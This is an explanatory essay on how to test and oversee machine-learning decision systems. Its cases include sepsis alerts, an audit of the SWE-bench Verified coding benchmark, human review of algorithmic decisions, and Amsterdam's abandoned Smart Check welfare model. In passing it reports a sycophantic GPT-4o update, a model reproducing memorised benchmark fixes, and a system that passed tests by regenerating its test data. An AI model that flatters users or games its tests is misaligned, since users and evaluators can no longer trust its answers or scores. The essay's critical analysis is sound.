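Other alerts have made no difference. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order. The main treatment measure was 39.0 per cent in one condition and 38.9 per cent in the other.

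Random assignment leaves some patients without a system that might have helped them. Trials of rare outcomes also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10 to 9 per cent, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. An easier design compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups differ little apart from the alert. However, the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

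Staged release is slower, but it limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. Krentsel and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with replaying old cases. The system then runs in shadow mode, where it makes decisions on current cases but nobody acts on them. Next, its decisions take effect for a small group of cases, and then for gradually more, with a tested way to withdraw the system. The small group can reveal only fairly common failures. Even if none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the failure rate could still be 3 per cent.

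Slow harms are harder to catch. If a hospital starts using a system on 1 per cent of its patients and doubles the number every month, the system will cover everyone within seven months. A harm that takes three years to appear could therefore reach every patient before anyone notices it. The hospital could watch an early sign, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting, but that would be another proxy. It could also keep a random group of patients outside the system for three years, which would give a proper comparison but delay any benefit to them. Developers will probably have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, so the hospital needs a record of which version made each decision.

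### When the test has the same fault

More checks don't help if the test contains the same mistake as the system. If a hospital trains a model on bills and also tests it on bills, more testing will only make the hospital more certain that the model predicts bills. If the hospital's records omit people who never see a doctor, test cases drawn from those records will omit them too. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were also used in training.

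Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two faults of this kind. The requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and what the written requirements state. Testing the care programme's model on bills leaves such a gap. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a trained system.) Testing the programme's model only on people with regular check-ups leaves a gap of this second type.

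The key-value store that regenerated its test data was tested with predictable values and had no requirement to save users' data. Unpredictable values would have exposed the regeneration, but the requirement would still have been missing.

There is also an evaluation gap when the test accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. A formal proof can close this gap because it covers every case the assumptions allow, but it can't establish that the requirements and assumptions are right. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the other two gaps as closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and nobody can tell from a description of the world alone what it leaves out.

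Small, closed problems are an exception. An engineer can check a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers on all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but a hospital can't list all its future patients. Some gap may therefore remain in the hospital's testing, though it isn't necessarily large. The hospital still learns something useful by testing its model on blood pressure and blood sugar readings as well as bills, even though it can't prove anything about pain from those results.

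### The SWE-bench audit

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified kept many faulty tests despite careful screening. Its 500 problems come from real issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. Before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

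| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The description never gave that name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another problem, the description covered one error but the tests checked for three. The tests came with the original programmers' fixes and reflected choices that another programmer could reasonably have made differently.

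These faults affected about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those problems from the description alone, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark would have had little room to measure further progress.

Models could still pass a faulty test if they had seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the problem description didn't require but that appeared in the project's release notes. For some problems, every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. The benchmark therefore also had a model gap, because its design relied on the problems being new to the models.

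OpenAI's audit examined problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but not tests that accept wrong ones. Krentsel and colleagues cite another audit, which found that 7.8 per cent of the fixes accepted by SWE-bench Verified failed the developers' own tests. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

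### The Epic sepsis model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model, but its AUC in the study was 0.63, well below the company's own figures.

The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of the stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases (1,709). About one alert in eight was right. Doctors often recognise sepsis without help, so the researchers also counted the patients identified by the model who had not received timely antibiotics, and found only 183.

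Epic's test had produced better figures partly because it had much the same fault as the model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. If clinicians overlooked a case, the test was likely to overlook it too. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, said that Epic's definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals and patients, though he didn't call its analysis wrong.

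In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they first removed predictions made after a patient met the definition of sepsis, then those made after any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

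| Predictions included | AUC | Cases found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, so the model was useless for ranking patients whom doctors had not yet begun to treat. Part of the fall in AUC may reflect how little information the records contain early in a stay, which is when a hospital most needs a warning.

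Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. This is a substantial improvement, but false alarms remain common. At a threshold that found 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to find 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

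The second version's test counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so when the doctors and the model both missed a case, it was recorded as a correct decision. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. This effect was probably small, because the four health systems recorded about as much sepsis as before. Running the model without showing alerts would have avoided it, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

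In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Alerts were most often right under the definition that the developers had used in training. That definition also yielded the most cases, which makes any alert more likely to be right.

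Even that definition may set the wrong deadline. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. A warning 3 hours before that point would count as early in a test but would come 4 hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

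### Whether good outcomes are evidence enough

In response to Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and found that it helped patients. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the MetroHealth trial, also objected, saying in a Case Western Reserve University statement that recent studies had tested the score in isolation rather than as a hospital would use it. If patients do better with the alerts, the AUC may seem unimportant.

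Even a weak model can help if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare antibiotics sooner, which is a good argument for using an alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower with alert systems, although other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. In the MetroHealth trial, patients got antibiotics sooner with the alert, but Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither deaths nor length of stay differed significantly between the groups.

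But results like these compare a system with what the hospital did before or would do without it, so they don't show how much better the decisions could have been. In the care programme, the doctors alone would have prevented 90 admissions a year, and the reviewed model prevents 130. A perfect trial would measure this gain of 40 whether the benchmark rule could prevent 135 admissions or 200, but the residual loss would be 5 in the first case and 70 in the second.

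The MetroHealth trial likewise tested one alert combined with one way of responding to it. With a better model, the same pharmacists might have cut the wait to 1.5 hours, but the trial had no group that tested this.

To detect the remaining loss, the hospital has to test its system against a rival. It can run the rival without acting on its choices, then assign places by lottery among the patients on whom the two systems disagree, as it could when comparing targets. If the rival would prevent 150 admissions with the same number of places and the same amount of review, the current system's loss is at least 20 admissions. If the rival does no better, the loss could still be large, because the hospital has tried only one alternative. A model trained on a different target is a more useful comparison, because a rival trained on the same bills would probably choose many of the same patients.

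## Having people review decisions and deciding how much to check

A trial or an audit measures how the hospital's system performs on average, but it doesn't help a patient whom the model has just ranked wrongly. To catch that error, someone has to check the decision before it takes effect. In the care programme, the nurses' review prevented 20 more admissions a year and cost the equivalent of 10. The net benefit of review isn't always this large, and sometimes review makes decisions worse.

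### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost plus the harm from wrong corrections:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and L is the loss if a wrong decision stands. The cost of the check is c, f is the chance that the reviewer makes a right decision wrong, and H is the resulting harm.

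Suppose a nurse's time costs $20 per file reviewed and a mistake of either kind costs $1,000. The nurse corrects 60 per cent of the model's wrong decisions but wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right ones. If the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a check avoids an expected loss of $60 but costs $20 in time and an expected $45 in new mistakes, so the hospital should skip it. If the model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the check avoids $120 and costs $60 in total, so it is worth doing.

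The break-even error rate is about 10.8 per cent. If the hospital ignored wrong corrections, it would calculate a rate of 3.3 per cent and pay for many harmful reviews. Halving the nurse's own mistakes would lower the true break-even rate to 7.2 per cent.

### Which cases to review

Reviewing some cases can be worthwhile even when the average error rate is too low to justify reviewing all of them. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 per cent of 800 easy cases and 30 per cent of 200 doubtful ones, for an overall error rate of 10 per cent. With the same nurse, reviewing all 1,000 files would lose the hospital $5,000, while reviewing only the doubtful ones would gain it $25,000.

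Error rates can differ widely within a single task. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Checking the data extracted from the papers led to 6 corrections to the type of setting and 137 to the total number of decisions. A reviewer with time to check only one of these columns would have caught far more errors by checking the number of decisions.

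The model's uncertainty makes doubtful cases easy to find, but it doesn't reveal errors that come from a wrong label. The model trained to predict high spending gave patient A, who had the most to gain from the care programme, a probability of 0.01, so a nurse who saw only the uncertain cases would never open A's file. The hospital also needs some random checks, and perhaps a rule that sends the nurse every patient with several untreated conditions, whatever the score.

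The reviewer should also be able to learn something that could change the decision. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) works out when a principal should delegate a case to someone with private information. Delegating helps only if that information could lead the person to either decision and the principal would agree with whichever one they chose.

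Suppose the hospital wants to enrol everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. The model gives one patient a risk of 12 per cent, and a phone call would change that to either 4 or 30 per cent. The call is useful because the hospital would not enrol the patient at 4 per cent. Another patient has a risk of 60 per cent, which a call would change to either 40 or 75 per cent. The hospital would enrol him in either case, so the call would not affect its decision.

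Now suppose the nurse thinks the programme is too crowded and enrols only people above 35 per cent. She would turn the first patient away whatever she heard on the phone, and the hospital would do better to enrol him without asking her. Xu proves that requiring a human decision in every case can make some decisions worse when the person's priorities differ from the principal's. The person need not be selfish, because Xu's definition of different priorities includes traits such as an excessive fear of losses.

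### Why reviewers check too little

A reviewer may also skip checks that would be worthwhile for the hospital. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She chooses the option that is best for her, given her own stake in success and the effort each option takes.

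In the paper's illustrative setting, a success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which also bears 30 per cent of her effort costs. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. For example, a worker might need 2.5 units of effort to do the task herself and 1 unit for a thorough check, which catches 23 per cent of the AI's errors.

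| Change in the worker's behaviour | Effect on worker | Effect on institution |
|---|---|---|
| Hands the task over unchecked instead of doing it | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| Adds a thorough check | −0.35 | +1.21 |

She therefore hands the task to the AI and doesn't check its work. The AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time, so a check would catch an error in only about 8 per cent of tasks. That is too few to justify her effort, though it would justify the institution's share.

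A better AI system can make this worse. For example, a worker might need only 1 unit of effort to do a task herself and be unable to spot the AI's errors. With the AI at 65 per cent, she would lose 1.4 units in success by handing over the task, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, she would lose only 0.7, so she hands it over. The institution is then 1 unit worse off than with the weaker AI. Huang and colleagues show that such switches are typically sudden, because in their basic model the worker's best choice is to hand over either every task or none.

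The harm depends on the worker and the institution having different payoffs. If their payoffs were the same, whatever suited her would suit the institution too. This is therefore an ordinary conflict of interest by the test for conflicting interests. Even a worker who shares the institution's aims will check too little if she overestimates the AI, and Huang and colleagues find that overestimation makes excessive delegation worse.

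One remedy is to pay for checking. If the institution gave the first worker 0.5 units for each thorough check, both would gain. But the institution has to be able to observe the checking. A worker paid for the minutes a file stays open on her screen can leave it open without checking it.

Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but got 15 cases completely right, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents this as an illustration, not a test of the model.

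### When the stakes are too high for an imperfect check

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that an imperfect check becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, but only up to a point, if the decision-maker can decline to act and accept a fixed loss.

Their example is an AI agent that has a customer's address on file from sixty days ago and is about to ship something. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the address is wrong. Declining to ship costs $50. A check costs $2 and gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The best choice depends on what a lost parcel would cost:

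| Cost of a lost parcel | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $122 | ship without checking |
| $122 to $3,900 | check first |
| Above $3,900 | decline without checking |

Even if the check confirms the address, there is a 1.2 per cent chance that the address is wrong. For a $5,000 parcel, that is an expected loss of $61, which is more than the $50 cost of declining. The agent should decline whatever the check shows, so there is no reason to pay for the check.

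With a perfect check, the upper limit disappears as long as the check costs less than $45. It can also disappear if declining does more harm as the stakes rise. This is common in medicine, where leaving a very ill patient untreated does more harm than leaving a mildly ill one untreated. A hospital should therefore look for a more reliable second opinion on its most serious cases, rather than conclude that they don't need one.

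The paper tested a more elaborate version of this rule on AI agents in two simulated environments, not on human reviewers. In one, the rule reduced the cost of checking by 33.9 per cent compared with choosing all the checks in advance, and neither method let a harmful action through. In the other, it reduced the cost by 21.3 per cent, but about 8 per cent of cases still ended in a harmful action.

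### Whether reviewers correct the right decisions

The best evidence that people and a model can work well together comes from child protection in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years.

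Over the following months, children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before, so the improvement came from investigating different ones. The effect on the index is small and only just statistically significant, and hospital visits are a proxy for maltreatment.

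The score relied mainly on a family's history with the agency, so it left out the current allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, and the team would investigate anyway. Notes from the meetings suggest that having the score freed the workers to think about what had changed in the family.

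The trial compared teams with and without the score, so it shows that the score helped people but not directly that people improved on the score. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They conclude that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. When judges overrode it, 90 per cent were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the researchers had to account for the missing outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail.

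Random overrides do more damage than one might think. If an algorithm is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a judge reverses 30 of them at random, she will on average correct four or five mistakes and create about 25 new ones, leaving 64 right decisions.

These two studies are compatible, because judges might decide better with an algorithm than without one and still be wrong to override it. A laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, which *Man and machine* (2026) describes in a review of AI in the courts, found that people who saw an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but were much less accurate than the algorithm itself.

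Over-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which people follow advice they should have rejected. It is hard to measure from how often people agree with a system. *Man and machine* reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, which could be too often or too rarely, depending on which recommendations they rejected.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found clearer evidence that advice itself can sway people. She used a natural experiment in which judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the risk predictions had not changed. New information about the defendants therefore can't explain the difference.

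### What explanations can reveal

Reviewers often get a post-hoc explanation, a simplified description of a model too complex to read. It might list the features that most influence the predictions. If last year's spending topped the list, that would be a useful clue that the care programme's model was predicting bills. But an explanation describes the model, so it can't establish whether a label was correct or a patient got better.

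A simplified explanation of a model also leaves things out. Suppose a model predicts a 40 per cent risk for patients with heart failure and 20 per cent for everyone else, with half of the patients in each group, but wrongly subtracts 15 percentage points for the 4 per cent of patients who live in remote villages. If the two features are unrelated, heart failure accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the predictions. An explanation limited to one feature would name heart failure, and its readers would not learn that the model underestimates the villagers' risk.

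Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this problem for a regulator who oversees a lender. The regulator sees only a simple summary of the lender's model, based on a few variables. She can dictate what that summary must look like, but the lender is free to choose the rest of the model. The best summary for her is therefore the one that best captures the difference between what she wants and what the lender wants, even if another summary would capture more of the model's behaviour.

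They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables, assuming a regulator who wanted similar approval rates for minority and other applicants.

| Restriction on the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Simple model only | 3.5 |
| Complex model, summary of average behaviour | 0.9 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at the gap | close to 0 |

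The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. The general-purpose summary removed most of the gap, so the targeted summary's advantage was fairly modest in this case.

Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender and the regulator have misaligned preferences. Without that assumption, we have no reason to expect anyone to exploit what a simple summary of the model leaves out, and an honest lender would fix an error as soon as the regulator pointed it out. But many different models would still share the same summary, so an error outside it stays hidden whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

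Unintentional errors may even be harder to find this way. A regulator who suspects discrimination knows which variables to ask about, but a hospital whose model has an unintentional fault often doesn't know what to check. The hospital can request separate summaries for the groups it is most worried about, such as villagers or patients without a regular doctor.

Explanations aren't essential for good review either. The social workers in Colorado knew what went into the score and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child's score was high.

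### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in credit, welfare and justice. Developers must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must design the system so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance, and overriding or stopping it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both the developer and the organisation must monitor the system once it is in use.

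These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act requires the conditions under which review could work, but not evidence that a particular reviewer improves decisions. A bail judge has the competence and authority to review them, but might still be among the 90 per cent who don't improve them.

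### Whether review mainly shifts blame

Critics argue that human review mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. If a hospital makes a nurse sign 200 decisions an hour, she can't read the files, but her signature will still be on any decision that turns out to be wrong.

Blame affects how people use algorithms. Albright's results are consistent with judges following lenient recommendations because the recommendation shields them from blame if the defendant commits a crime. Elections seem to push judges in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the election. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the added public scrutiny did not noticeably improve their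 decisions.

The Colorado trial is a strong counterexample. The social workers had information that the score lacked, colleagues to argue with, and full authority to ignore the score, and children were hospitalized less often. We can't tell from one trial which of these mattered most. Authority alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the bail judges had it too. Extra information alone may not be enough either, because judges also see the defendant in court, and that impression can mislead them.

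The critics are probably right about review when reviewers have no time to disagree, and an organisation can check fairly easily whether its own reviewers are in that position. Suppose a nurse has approved all of a model's last 2,000 decisions. If the model were wrong in 5 per cent of cases and she caught 60 per cent of its mistakes, she would have corrected about 60 decisions. The hospital could slip 20 files with known mistakes into her pile. If she approves those too, it should give her more time for each file or stop paying for the review.

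## Finding the source of loss in a real system

Adding known errors to the cases a nurse reviews tests one reviewer. When a whole system performs poorly, the cause may lie in any earlier step, and outsiders can rarely see the evidence for more than one or two of them. Amsterdam's welfare office is an exception. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and it abandoned the model in November 2023 after a live pilot.

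The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests. Officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The city could have altered the totals, but the reporters saw no sign that it did.

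### From the city's aims to a trained model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told MIT Technology Review that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong (*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025, reprinted by the Pulitzer Center).

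The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* summarises internal documents in which the city aimed to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. Recipients have to repay benefits they weren't entitled to, so catching an error early can prevent a debt. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

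The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

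### Measuring the bias and reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these percentages for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
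| Wrong flags among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrong flags among all flags | 39.6 | 33.3 |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants fare worse by the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

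The developers changed the weights of the training cases to correct the bias by nationality. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have a positive label, but only 40 of 100 Western ones do. Giving the 60 a weight of 0.83 and the 40 a weight of 1.25, and adjusting the negative cases in the opposite direction, makes the weighted share of positive labels 50 per cent in both groups. The model is then less likely to treat signs of a non-Western nationality as signs of risk. Reweighting doesn't correct any wrong labels, and half of all the cases are still positive.

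The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city hadn't checked for it. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

### The live pilot

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The pilot's results differed from the test results in almost every respect.

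| | Caseworkers | Original model, tests | Reweighted model, tests | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | non-Dutch, by 30% | about equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | women | men, by 14% | men, about as before | women, by 22% |
| Accuracy compared with caseworkers | | | 20% better | no better |

Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, when the purpose was to flag fewer.

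Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

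### Whether anyone gained from the errors

The project team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if the bias persisted, so the team had some interest in favourable test results. But it gave outsiders the code and reported the poor pilot results. Deloitte approved the project and was paid for its work, but city staff built the model, and nothing published suggests that Deloitte influenced the model's scores.

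Honest error is the best explanation for most of the shortfall. Some applicants gain by hiding income, but that would mostly make the model miss cases, and the main complaint about the pilot was that it flagged too many people who had done nothing wrong. An independent rerun of the original tests would show whether the team had judged its own model too generously, but the city could not reproduce how it had split its data into training and test cases.

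### The objective

If only the objective were at fault, the model would predict its label well, but the applications it selected would do little for the city's aims. In the pilot, Smart Check was no better than caseworkers even at finding applications worth investigating, which is what its developers had trained it to do, so a bad objective can't explain the result on its own.

It may still have contributed. A yes-or-no label treats an error worth €20 a month like one worth €500, although the city wanted to save money and prevent debts. More than half of the training cases also had a positive label, which is odd because, by Bodaar's figures, more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The two figures may cover different investigations, or staff may have labelled some applications as worth investigating even though the investigation found nothing.

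The city could have settled this by training a second model to predict the amount of benefit wrongly paid and having investigators examine the applications where the two models disagreed.

### The data

The evidence that the data was at fault is stronger. The training table contained only people already selected for investigation, so its labels were selective, and it had a much higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary applications are likely to have. Both are facts about the table, but we can only infer how much they contributed to the failure.

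Selective labels could explain the bias in the original model. Suppose caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on a slight suspicion but non-Dutch applicants only on a strong one. They would wrongly investigate more Dutch people, and a larger share of the non-Dutch people they investigated would turn out to have made errors. A model trained on those investigations would learn that non-Dutch applicants were riskier, even if the two groups were equally honest. The same could have happened with women and men. In both cases, the original model was biased in the opposite direction to the caseworkers, which fits this explanation. But a real difference between the groups could produce the same labels, and only an investigation of randomly chosen applicants could tell the two explanations apart.

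Vague labels may have made things worse. There are no published figures on how often investigators agreed on a label, or whether they disagreed more about some groups than others. The city could have measured both by having two investigators independently relabel a few hundred old files.

The bias changed direction again in the pilot, and the reason for this is less clear. The applications may have changed since the tests, or staff may have judged them differently once their decisions had consequences. Some of the change could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the model treated men and women alike. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for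 the real gap.

### The training settings

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because wrong flags outnumbered missed cases by much more in the pilot than before. The high share of positive training cases makes this plausible. Suppose half of the training cases were positive, but only 7 per cent of live applications deserved investigation. If the two sets differed in no other way, a score of 0.56 would correspond to odds of

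(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only applicants with at least a 56 per cent chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. The 7 per cent is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the right threshold could be quite different, but the direction of the error is clear.

Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the threshold. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would have made the flags more accurate only if the model ranked people well. The city could check this with results it already has. Suppose caseworkers would flag 100 applications and be right about 50, while the model flagged 200 and was right about 100. If 70 of the model's 100 highest-scoring applications deserved investigation, the model would have been more accurate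 than the caseworkers at a higher threshold. If only 50 did, raising the threshold would have halved the number of investigations without improving accuracy.

The reweighting is a less likely cause of the final reversal, because the same reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally in the tests. Running the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications would show how the reweighting affected the pilot results. The city could also have retrained the model several times with different seeds and penalties, because with only 3,400 cases the gaps between groups might have varied a lot between versions.

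### The tests

The tests were clearly at fault, because they predicted better accuracy and little bias by nationality, and the pilot showed neither. One likely reason is that the test cases had the same problem as the training data. In the first table, 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, and these made up 25.9 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. So about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants needed no investigation and 47 per cent needed one. The same calculation gives 60 per cent needing one among non-Dutch applicants. Both shares are far above 7 per cent, so the test cases were probably much more suspicious than ordinary applications.

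The tests also revealed little about missed cases. Investigators re-examined only the applications that the model flagged, and an unflagged application counted as correct if caseworkers had seen no problem with it either. The tests therefore could not detect errors that both the model and the caseworkers had missed.

Even the pilot may have lacked a proper comparison. According to the MIT Technology Review article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says instead that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare its results with theirs. The pilot showed that Smart Check fell short, but it didn't reveal the cause.

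The most useful missing evidence is a random sample of ordinary applications, examined by investigators who couldn't see the scores. Such a sample would have shown the true share of applications with errors, the cases that both the model and the caseworkers missed, and any real differences between groups. Investigators could have re-examined the files without consequences for applicants, as they did in the first tests.

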